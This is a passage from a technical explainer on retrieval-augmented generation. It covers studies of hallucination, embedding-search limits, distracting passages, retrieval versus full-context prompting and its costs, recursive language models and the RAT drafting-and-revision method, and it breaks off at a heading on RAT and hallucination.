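In a conversation about Elvis Presley, BART's reply gave "Love Me Do" as its favourite of his albums and dated it to 1999. FiD-RAG's reply gave "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly dated it to 1956. RAG-Token hallucinated more than RAG-Sequence, which is consistent with the concern about mixing passages. Hallucination also got worse in both RAG-Token and FiD-RAG when they were given more passages.

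These were large improvements, but BART had only 400 million parameters and stored little factual knowledge, so retrieval could correct many of its errors. Retrieval helps less when a model can already answer most of the questions correctly, and it can still make answers worse.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, tested this with longer answers. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answer 100 questions from patients and 100 cases in the style of a medical licensing exam, each with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers. For each question they listed the facts that a good answer must include, 1,924 in all. Eighteen medical experts checked the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

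The experts judged 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62.0% with it. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of individual statements judged factual also fell, by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. Chance may explain part of GPT-4o's drop, which amounts to 12 answers out of 200, but there was no sign of the improvement that Shuster and colleagues had seen.

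The search returned 16 passages per question, but only 21.8% of them contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of questions none did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the required facts. GPT-4o then cited just under half of the relevant passages it received, and more than half of the retrieved passages it cited were irrelevant.

Retrieval also led the models to leave out required facts. When the search missed the evidence for a fact, Llama included that fact 46.7% of the time without retrieval and 39.4% with it, while GPT-4o's rate fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. When the search found the evidence and the answer cited it, both models included the fact more often than they did without retrieval. Part of that increase is expected, since an answer that cites a passage tends to repeat its contents. The decrease is stronger evidence of retrieval's effect, because the search results did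 not depend on what the model wrote.

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the pipeline. The model first wrote down its reasoning about the case, and the software used that reasoning to write a better query. A filter trained on the experts' judgments then removed irrelevant passages. They tested this on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and on 1,278 difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. These tests score a final answer, so they are weaker evidence about long texts. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

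| Model | Benchmarks, ordinary RAG | Benchmarks, improved RAG | *JAMA* cases, ordinary RAG | *JAMA* cases, improved RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Improved retrieval helped the weakest model most and did not help GPT-5.4. This is probably because GPT-5.4 had already learned in training most of what medical textbooks and published cases contain, so the passages added little and sometimes misled it. Retrieval would probably help more with a new guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's record, none of which the model could have learned in training. Kim and colleagues make the same point about what their tests leave out. The study shows that developers cannot assume retrieval will help, but it does not show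 that retrieval usually makes answers worse, because it covers one field and its results depended on the choice of collection.

### Where the search goes wrong

Cutting documents into passages can separate a statement from its subject. If the cut in the Forth Bridge article fell one sentence earlier, the passage might read "The Prince of Wales opened it in March 1890", with the bridge's name in the previous passage. Its embedding would reflect a prince and a date, so a search for the bridge might miss it. Even if the search returned the passage, the model would have to infer what "it" referred to. The same problem arises when a cut separates an exception from its rule or a table row from its headings. Developers can reduce the problem by letting neighbouring passages overlap or putting the document's title in front of each one. Longer passages also keep more context, but they take up more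 of the prompt and cover more subjects, which makes their embeddings less specific.

Passages similar to a question also don't always help answer it. When a user asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search in Kim and colleagues' study returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama included some of this material in its answer. In a less obvious case, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined whether it was safe.

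A single search often works poorly when the answer depends on several documents. To answer "Who was prime minister when the Forth Bridge opened?", a system needs the bridge's opening date and a list of prime ministers. The question resembles the passage about the bridge, but the list of prime ministers doesn't mention the bridge, and the system can't search for 1890 until it has read the first passage. Each additional passage needed also adds a chance of failure, as each additional step does in a long task. If the search finds each necessary passage 80% of the time, independently, it finds two out of two 64% of the time and four out of four 41% of the time.

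*Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) names HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue as tests that expose such failures. A model can answer these tests correctly even when the search missed a fact, because it may have learned that fact in training. The study therefore scores retrieval separately and compares accuracy between prompts that contained all the evidence and prompts that did not. For long answers, *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) breaks the request into sub-questions and has a language model judge how many the retrieved text can answer. This is a better measure than the rank of the best passage, since a report needs many facts and ten passages that repeat the same fact are of little use.

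### What a vector of fixed size can represent

Better training cannot remove every failure of embedding search. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko et al., 2025) proved that embeddings of a fixed size cannot return every possible combination of top results if the collection is large enough.

The theorem concerns n documents and queries whose embeddings are vectors of d numbers, all of length 1. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents there is some query that scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number γ is a safety margin, which Weller and colleagues take to be about 0.1 in practice. Writing C(n, k) for the number of different sets of k documents, the theorem states that

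C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and so d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

The proof is a packing argument. Each set needs its own query vector. If two sets differ, their queries must rank some pair of documents in opposite orders by a clear margin, so the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ small ones.

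For a million documents and a margin of 0.1, each vector needs at least 12 numbers to return every possible pair, 52 for every set of ten, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers. The theorem therefore shows that vectors of that size cannot return every set of 1,000 documents, but it does not rule out returning every set of ten, which is closer to what RAG needs.

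The true requirement is higher than this minimum. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without using any text, until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. For 100 documents the theorem requires at least 4 numbers per vector, but this method needed more than 18. Extending the trend, they estimate that vectors of 1,024 numbers could handle all pairs among about 4 million documents, though the estimate is rough because it goes far beyond the sizes they tested.

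The LIMIT dataset was built to test real embedding models. It contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people and what they like, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Exactly two profiles answer each query. The answers all come from a group of 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results. Even when the collection held only the 46 relevant profiles, they put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in the top two. BM25 scored close to perfect because the query and the profile use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small collection with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and most embedding models beat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a reranker with the 46 profiles in its prompt, answered all 1,000 queries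 correctly.

The theorem does not explain these failures. Weller and colleagues found that vectors of 12 numbers can represent the small collection, and the models they tested used vectors of 1,024 to 4,096. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the query embedding. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the correct answers to compute the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors would have found at least 95% of the relevant documents. The vectors that trained networks produced rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. A real system cannot compute its query vectors from the answers, so 95% is not a realistic target, but the result means that the document embeddings usually could support the right ranking.

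Training on LIMIT did not teach an embedding model to use that room. Wikum and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B on 70% of the queries, and it learned those perfectly. On the rest, it found only 6.8% of the correct profiles, although all of them had appeared in training as answers to other queries. A multi-vector model, which stores a vector for every token rather than one for the whole text, found 99.8%. It can match "Hawaiian pizza" in the query directly to the same words in the profile.

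*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs families of queries and documents for which single vectors must grow exponentially to rank the documents correctly, while multi-vector embeddings need only polynomial size. For ordinary questions that need a few passages, poor query embeddings look like a larger problem than the limits of single vectors. Combining embedding search with keyword search and a reranker is sensible because they fail in different ways, but it will not solve everything. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) reports that BM25, a keyword search method, also fails on a version of LIMIT with added distractors that are close in meaning to the right profiles.

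### Why more passages can lower accuracy

A developer who does not trust the ranking can raise k. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) measured how often at least one of the top passages contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. With the Contriever embedding model, the share was 25.0% for one passage, 47.8% for four and 60.9% for ten. Going from four passages to ten therefore found the answer to about 13 more questions in every 100, but it also added six passages to every prompt, most of them useless.

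In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave four language models growing numbers of passages and measured the accuracy of their answers to questions from the same set. When the passages came from e5, a strong embedding model, accuracy first rose, then levelled off or fell sharply. When they came from BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or dipped only slightly. This is surprising because e5 was the better search method. Its top 40 passages included a relevant one for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25.

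Distractors explain this, and they are more misleading when they come from a strong search method. Jin and colleagues, who call them hard negatives, tested this by giving three models one passage with the answer and a growing number of wrong ones. Wrong passages from e5, a strong method, harmed performance more than those from BM25 or passages picked at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with distractors. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) confirms, using other measures, that stronger search methods return more distracting passages.

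Cuconasu and colleagues found the same harm from distractors. When Llama 2 received only the passage with the answer, it was right 56.4% of the time. Adding one distractor before that passage lowered accuracy to 42.8%, and surrounding the passage with 18 distractors lowered it to 18.0%. In one example, Llama 2 was asked who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo. The correct passage names Lando Calrissian, but Llama 2 answered "Han Solo" when it also received two distractors about the ship.

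But Cuconasu and colleagues also found that random passages could help. With 14 random passages before the correct one, Llama 2's accuracy rose slightly, to 58.6%. Another model, MPT, improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. When they used real search results instead of a guaranteed correct passage, random additions raised Llama 2's accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms. Reddit posts worked even better than Wikipedia passages, and strings of random words also helped. They suggested retrieving three to five passages and filling the rest of the prompt with random text.

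Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) largely settled the matter in *The Powerless Noise*. They reproduced the original result, then examined the set-up. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, offered a code for "no answer" and omitted the chat format that the models expected. The output was also cut off after 15 tokens. Many responses were marked wrong because they ended too early or gave the code even though the prompt contained the answer. In some conditions, these failures were more common when the prompt held only the correct passage, so adding random text seemed to help.

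Llama 3 was the clearest case. It scored 14.6% under the original instructions with the correct passage alone, and almost three-quarters of its outputs were blanks or placeholder text. It behaved more normally when random passages were added. Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed both the length limit and the code from the instructions. The table gives accuracy with the correct passage alone and with 14 random passages before it.

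| Model | Original prompt, alone | Original prompt, with 14 random | Revised prompt, alone | Revised prompt, with 14 random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

With the revised prompt, random passages no longer helped any of the five models. With another wording, they still helped Qwen2.5 slightly, raising its score from 76.1% to 78.4%, but did not help the other four. These results are not a good reason to pad prompts with random text.

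Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the distractor experiment only with the original prompt, so the same faults may have exaggerated how much distractors hurt Llama 2. The evidence that distractors do some harm is much stronger. Jin and colleagues found it in other models, and Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 recovered most of its lost accuracy when better queries and a filter improved the passages it received.

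The best k therefore depends on the search method and on what happens to the passages before the model reads them. Jin and colleagues suggest putting the highest-ranked passages at the two ends of the list and the lowest-ranked in the middle, where models tended to overlook them. Reordering made little difference with few passages but helped consistently with many. It may help less now, since the *HELMET* tests no longer found the middle to be the weakest position on long inputs.

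Filtering is probably more useful. Kim and colleagues varied k from 1 to 64 for two Llama models. The gains from ordinary RAG stayed small at every k, but with better queries and the filter they generally grew with k. The filter still made many mistakes. In a sample of the *JAMA* cases, 36.3% of the retrieved passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited were irrelevant. Kim and colleagues advise comparing any RAG system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, search method or collection changes.

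## Retrieving passages or giving the model the whole text

Some context windows now hold a million tokens, enough for a long novel or several equipment manuals. When the whole source fits, a developer can skip retrieval and put everything in the prompt. This avoids the risk that retrieval will miss a relevant passage, but the longer input exposes the model to long-context errors, including the accuracy it loses from length alone. Developers of agents face the same choice with conversation history, and putting the full history in the prompt is a common baseline for evaluating memory systems.

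### The 2024 comparison and Self-Route

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (Zhuowan Li and colleagues, 2024) compared retrieving passages with giving the model the whole text, using 1,930 questions from nine datasets. Seven datasets covered stories, research papers, Wikipedia articles, meeting transcripts and other documents, averaging 3,600 to 18,400 words. The other two covered novels of about 147,000 words. For retrieval, software cut each document into 300-word passages and gave the model the five that best matched the question.

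The table gives average scores out of 100, which combine several measures. Self-Route is a hybrid of the two approaches. The last column gives the tokens it used as a share of those used when the model reads the whole text.

| Model | Context window | Full text | Retrieval | Self-Route | Self-Route's tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 49.7 | 37.3 | 46.4 | 38% |
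| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 48.7 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 61% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16,000 | 32.1 | 30.3 | 35.3 | 39% |

All three models did better with the full text than with retrieval, though the difference was small for GPT-3.5-Turbo. On the novels, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with retrieval because its context window could hold only a small part of each book.

Retrieving more passages narrowed the gap with the full text. On the seven datasets of shorter documents, Gemini scored 37.9 with five passages and 44.1 with 50, compared with 45.5 for the full text. But 50 passages used 95% as many tokens as the full text, so retrieval barely shortened the input.

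Zhuowan Li and colleagues also found that the two methods gave exactly the same answer to 63% of questions, including some that both got wrong. For those questions, paying for the model to read the whole document did not change the answer. Self-Route tries to use the whole document only when it is needed. The model first receives the question and the five passages, with an instruction to write "unanswerable" if the passages are not enough. If it does, the software sends the question again with the whole document; otherwise, the software accepts the answer. Gemini answered 77% of the questions at the first step, and GPT-4o answered 57%.

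Self-Route depends on the model declining to answer when the retrieved passages lack the evidence. Suppose a user asks when the Forth Bridge opened and the search returns only a passage about the Forth Road Bridge. If the model answers "1964", the year the road bridge opened, Self-Route returns that answer without giving the model the full document that would correct it. When a model guesses instead of abstaining, Self-Route therefore uses fewer tokens but is less accurate.

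These models are several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the reasons retrieval failed are still useful. Some questions needed several steps, such as finding a song's performer and then that person's nationality. Others were too general to make a good query ("What did the group think about Dave leaving?"), were too long and complex, or required an understanding of the whole story.

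The wording of a question can greatly affect accuracy with retrieval. In one test, Gemini had to find a passkey hidden in irrelevant text. When the question asked for "the passkey", Gemini was right 80.3% of the time with retrieval and 65.3% with the full text. When the question asked for "the special token" instead, accuracy fell to 4.6% with retrieval but was 69.3% with the full text.

### How the result depends on the model, the length and the question

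Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the *LaRA* benchmark for this comparison. It contains 2,326 questions about novels, financial reports and research papers. The documents are close to 32,000 or 128,000 tokens long and fit in the models' context windows. The researchers changed the characters' names in the novels to make it harder for models to answer from what they had learned in training. They tested eleven models both with the full text and with five retrieved passages of 600 tokens each.

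The table gives accuracy with the full text minus accuracy with retrieval, in percentage points, averaged over the models. A positive number means the full text was better.

| Kind of question | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding one fact | +0.1 | −5.3 |
| Reasoning or calculation | +4.7 | −1.4 |
| Comparing parts of the text | +15.2 | +14.3 |
| Recognising that the answer is absent | −10.4 | −22.4 |
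| Overall | +2.4 | −3.7 |

The full text did worse relative to retrieval as documents got longer, but most of retrieval's overall lead at 128,000 tokens came from one model. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 15.2% with the full text at that length and 53.3% with retrieval. Without that model, the full text led by an average of 4.8 points on the shorter documents and trailed by 0.2 on the longer ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 7 to 10 points higher with the full text, while most of the smaller models did better with retrieval.

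Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Retrieve*, found the same dependence on model strength within a single family of models. They graded answers to LaRA questions from 0 to 4, and the results here are with the models' thinking mode off.

| Model | Full text | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.89 | 3.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.37 | 3.18 |
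| Qwen3-235B | 3.46 | 3.32 |

Retrieving passages worked better than giving the model the whole text for the three smallest models and worse for the two largest. A small model gains more from a short prompt than it loses from the passages that retrieval misses.

The kind of question matters as much as the model. Comparison questions are hard for retrieval because the search has to find both sides, and the question may describe only one of them in detail. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches find at least one of the needed passages far more reliably than all of them. It also points to questions that identify a document by its author. If a question is about a result in "Smith et al." and the passage with the result does not mention Smith, the search has little to match. The paper's test on news articles favored the full-text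 prompt, however, because that prompt always contained the right articles and 20 others, while retrieval had to search all 609.

There is less evidence on summaries, which *LaRA* does not test. Zhuowan Li and colleagues included one dataset in which the model summarises what was said in a meeting about a given subject. Every model scored higher with the full text, by two points or less, but the score only measured how many words and phrases a summary shared with a reference. They excluded summaries of whole documents because those requests contain nothing specific to search for. For such summaries, the full text is the obvious choice if it fits in the context window.

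Retrieval has its clearest advantage when the document does not contain the answer. GPT-4o correctly declined to answer 56.3% of such questions when given 128,000 tokens of text, and 67.3% when given five passages. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the full text contains more irrelevant material that can lead a model to a false answer. Some of retrieval's advantage may also arise because a model given only 3,000 tokens will decline even questions that are answered elsewhere in the document. Still, this part of *LaRA* measures hallucination most directly, and both strong and weak models did better on it with retrieval.

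In two later studies, models did better with the full text, at least on questions that have an answer. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,124 questions about 103 novels, some close to a million tokens long. They removed every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% correctly with the whole novel and 50.1% with three retrieved passages of 512 tokens. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 72.1% and 50.7%. GPT-4.1-mini, which also has a million-token window, gained less than one percentage point from the full text.

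With those three passages, every model, however strong, scored between 43.5% and 52.3%, which suggests that the search limited the strong models. Three passages are also a very small sample of a novel, so retrieving more of them would probably have raised the scores. Searching repeatedly helped nearly all the models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 still did better with the whole book.

In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a collaborative robot. The three manuals totalled about 248,000 tokens. The models were right 73.1% of the time with all the manuals in the prompt and 65.4% with embedding search. In 52 cases only the full-text answer was correct, and in 27 only the retrieval answer was. The grader marked some sensible refusals as wrong when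 the expert's answer relied on information outside the manuals, so the scores are a poor measure of hallucination.

When accuracy matters most, the better default is therefore to give a strong model the whole text, provided it fits in the context window. Models released since these tests handle long inputs better, which should strengthen the case for using the whole text. It is less clear whether they are better at recognising when the text doesn't contain the answer, since the newest models still often guess when they do not know.

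### What one question costs

Providers usually charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. Suppose a developer can either send a model an entire 500,000-token archive or retrieve ten passages of 500 tokens each. Retrieval sends 5,000 tokens, a hundredth of the archive. Hamilton and colleagues list GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. That model's window holds only 400,000 tokens, so the example assumes a model with a larger window at the same prices. It also assumes a 500-token answer and ignores the short question and instructions.

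| | Full text | Ten passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Archive text in the prompt | 500,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
| Cost of that text | $0.375 | $0.00375 |
| Cost of the answer | $0.00225 | $0.00225 |
| Total for one question | $0.377 | $0.006 |
| Total for 1,000 questions | $377 | $6 |

Reading the full archive costs about 63 times as much as retrieving passages. Retrieval also requires embedding the archive, but at $0.02 per million tokens this is a one-time cost of one cent. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. With a 90% discount on the archive, the full read would cost about 4 cents, still more than six times as much as retrieval.

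A hybrid such as Self-Route pays for retrieval every time and for a full read whenever the model declines to answer. If r is the share of questions that go to the second step, the average cost here is

$0.006 + r × $0.377.

With r = 0.25 this is about 10 cents, nearly all of it for full reads. If even one question in 63 falls back to the full text, the total cost is double that of retrieval alone, so the saving depends on how well the software selects the questions that need the full text.

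Chen, Li and colleagues choose between retrieved passages and the full text before any search. Their method, called Pre-Route, gives a model the question, the document's title, type and length, and a short extract from its beginning. The model then follows written guidelines to judge whether a few passages are likely to be enough. When Qwen3-235B both made this choice and answered the questions, Pre-Route scored an average of 3.47 out of 4 and used the full text for 29% of questions. Self-Route scored 3.39 and used the full text for 41%. The gain over Self-Route is small, but Pre-Route reached the quality of always reading the full text.

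Whether the extra accuracy is worth paying for depends on how much harm an error would do. In the manuals study, a full read cost 11.8 cents per question on average, and embedding search cost 0.45 cents. Over 100 questions, using the full text would cost about $11.40 more and give nearly eight more correct answers, or roughly $1.50 per additional correct answer. That is cheap for a question about a robot's emergency stop but expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users. Response times did not differ significantly, so latency was not a reason to choose either method.

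### Letting the model search and split the text

The model can also work on a long text with tools. In a simple version of this from *LaRA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues split novels that were too long for the context window into parts, asked Qwen-2.5-7B the same question about each part, and took a vote among the answers. Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 67.7% to 87.9%, above the 76.0% that GPT-4o scored when the middle of each overlong book was cut out. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) reviews other systems, which build a tree of summaries that the model can navigate, or show it the gist of each page and let it look up the original.

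Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave the method of searching and splitting to the model. Their procedure works as follows.

1. Software stores the long text as a variable in a Python session. The model initially sees only a short description, with the text's length, its opening words and instructions for accessing the rest.
2. The model writes code to examine the text, for example by printing a page, searching for a word or cutting the text into sections.
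3. The software runs the code and shows the model only a short extract of any printed output, which keeps its context window from filling up.
4. The code can also send sections to another language model, with a question about each. These requests are called sub-calls, and their answers go into variables.
5. The model keeps writing code until it stores a final answer, which the software returns.

Suppose a user asks how many of the 10,000 letters in an archive complain about late trains. Retrieving ten letters is not enough to answer this, and a model that reads all 10,000 at once may lose count. A program can send each letter to a small model, record "yes" or "no", and count the "yes" answers exactly. The total will still be wrong if the small model misreads some letters.

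Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on four tasks. CodeQA contains questions about collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every line of the input and combine the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it must consider nearly every pair of entries. In the table, GPT-5 is the main model and GPT-5-mini handles the sub-calls.

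| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Whole text in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
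| Recursive method, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive method, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus without tools because the documents did not fit in its window of 272,000 tokens. The two OOLONG tasks are a better test of reading because the whole input fit in the window. On OOLONG-Pairs, the score rose from almost zero to 58.0 on an input of only 32,000 tokens. The gain on OOLONG was smaller, equivalent to six more correct answers out of 50.

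Much of the benefit comes from keeping the text outside the context window and letting the model search it with code. When OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, received the text as a file, it slightly beat the recursive method with one level of sub-calls on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. Sub-calls mattered more on the OOLONG tasks, where a keyword search cannot replace reading every line.

The procedure is often affordable. On BrowseComp-Plus, it cost an average of $0.99 per question with one level of sub-calls, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 just to read the documents. On OOLONG, it cost $0.43, three times as much as putting the text in the prompt. Costs varied widely because the model sometimes kept trying again when it could not find an answer.

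Extra levels of recursion helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs but hurt Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, whose OOLONG score fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. Qwen3-Coder often wrote faulty code, and the second level added more chances for such errors. A reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), also describes redundant sub-calls, long delays and rapidly growing token use.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) questions whether sub-calls are needed. Its method keeps the text in a programming session, but the model revises its programs using signs of its own uncertainty instead of sending sections to other models. On inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, with GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, recursion offered only marginal gains over this approach. This is consistent with the large drop that Zhang and colleagues saw on OOLONG without sub-calls, because they removed the sub-calls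 and put nothing in their place. A developer could reasonably start with a searchable file and a model that checks its own code, and add sub-calls for questions that depend on nearly every line.

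## Retrieving repeatedly while the model reasons and writes

A single search at the start works when the question identifies everything the model needs to look up, but a request for a long text seldom does. For example, a request for an engineer's biography may contain only a name. The model may need the date of a bridge contract for the fourth paragraph, but it can't search for that date until the draft reaches the contract.

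Short questions that depend on several documents have the same problem. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The model must first find out that Mack Rides built this roller coaster, then search for that company.

Several methods let the software search again while the model reasons or writes. Small errors compound over a long text, and a search partway through can catch one before the model builds on it.

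### How retrieval-augmented thoughts work

In *RAT* (retrieval-augmented thoughts; Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the model first writes a full draft and then checks it one step at a time.

1. The model receives the task, I, and writes a full draft with steps T₁ to Tₙ, without looking anything up. A step may be a paragraph, an action in a plan or part of a program's outline.
2. The software starts a working draft that contains only the first step.
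3. The model turns the task and the working draft into a search query. For programming tasks, the software skips this and searches with an embedding of the draft.
4. The software runs the search and puts the results in the prompt.
5. The model rewrites the working draft, correcting errors and adding missing details. If it finds nothing to change, it repeats the text as it stands.
6. The software adds the next step from the original draft and returns to stage 3, until the model has revised all n steps.

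With a star for revised steps, the query in round i is

Qᵢ = ToQuery(I, T*₁, …, T*ᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ).

If Rᵢ stands for the passages that this query finds, the model then writes T*₁ … T*ᵢ from the probabilities

p(· | I, T*₁, …, T*ᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ, Rᵢ).

The query thus depends on the corrected earlier steps and the uncorrected current step, but not yet on the later steps.

Suppose a user asks for a timeline of the American Civil War and the model drafts three steps. The second step dates the attack on Fort Sumter to 1860, a mistake that Wang and colleagues found in a real draft.

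| Round | Step from the draft | Query | Date in the retrieved passage | Step after revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lincoln won the presidency in November 1860. | Lincoln elected president date | November 1860 | Unchanged |
| 2 | The war began on 12 April 1860 with the attack on Fort Sumter. | American Civil War start date | 12 April 1861 | The war began on 12 April 1861 with the attack on Fort Sumter. |
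| 3 | Lee surrendered to Grant in April 1865. | Civil War Lee surrender date | April 1865 | Unchanged |

The search in round 2 still works despite the wrong year, because the query is about the event. Wang and colleagues observed that drafts usually contained errors in details such as dates, which did not stop a search engine from finding the right page. The method should work less well when the draft is wrong about its subject. For example, if the second step described a battle that never took place, the query would be about that battle.

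Correcting a step also does not automatically correct later steps that depend on it. The model wrote all three steps before the first search, so the third might have said that Lee surrendered "after five years of war", counting from 1860. If the passage retrieved about the surrender did not mention the war's length, the model would have to detect on its own that "five years" conflicts with the corrected start date. The model also rewrites the whole draft in every round, so it could introduce an error into a step that was already right.

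### What the RAT experiments measured

The table compares RAT with the same model answering directly, drafting step by step without retrieval, and using ordinary retrieval with one or five results. HumanEval and MBPP+ are sets of short programming problems, scored by the share of first attempts that pass all tests. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with large numbers. In the Minecraft task, the model plans how to make an item in the game, and the score is the share of plans that a simulator could carry out.

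| Task and model | Direct | Draft only | One result | Five results | RAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, GPT-4 | 57.3% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | 50.5% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 45.5% | 59.3% |
| MBPP+, CodeLlama-7B | 41.2% | 42.2% | 43.7% | 43.4% | 39.1% |
| GSM-Hard, GPT-3.5 | 51.3% | 44.7% | 51.3% | 56.8% | 67.3% |
| Minecraft plans, GPT-4 | 19.3% | 49.3% | 31.0% | 33.0% | 76.7% |
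| Creative writing rating, GPT-3.5 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 23.9 | 29.1 |

RAT did best on every row except MBPP+, where CodeLlama scored lower with it than with no help. Wang and colleagues suspect that small models are worse at using retrieved text. GPT-3.5 also lost about 1.5 points on MBPP, the original version of MBPP+.

In the Minecraft test, GPT-4 improved from 19% to 49% just by drafting its plan step by step, so repeated retrieval accounts for at most the other 27 points of the gain. Ordinary retrieval helped less than drafting did, probably because a search for the final item finds its recipe but not the recipes for the tools and materials needed to make it.

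Two further experiments with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval tested which parts of RAT matter. A single search with the whole draft as the query scored 53.9%, compared with 59.2% for RAT. A version that retrieved for every step of the original draft, without feeding each correction into the next query, scored 57.3%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap between this version and RAT is about three problems. Searching separately for each step seems to matter more than revising the steps in order.

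The creative-writing score is the hardest to interpret. It is based on three kinds of request, such as describing a person's life or summarising a war as a timeline, each with three subjects. More than ten annotators compared pairs of texts, and a rating system like the ones in chess converted their choices into scores. Every method starts at 25, so the reported 19.2% improvement has little meaning as a percentage. RAT's win rate of 81%, against 47% for direct answers, is more informative. The small drop with ordinary retrieval is well within the rating's margin of uncertainty.

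### Whether RAT reduces hallucination

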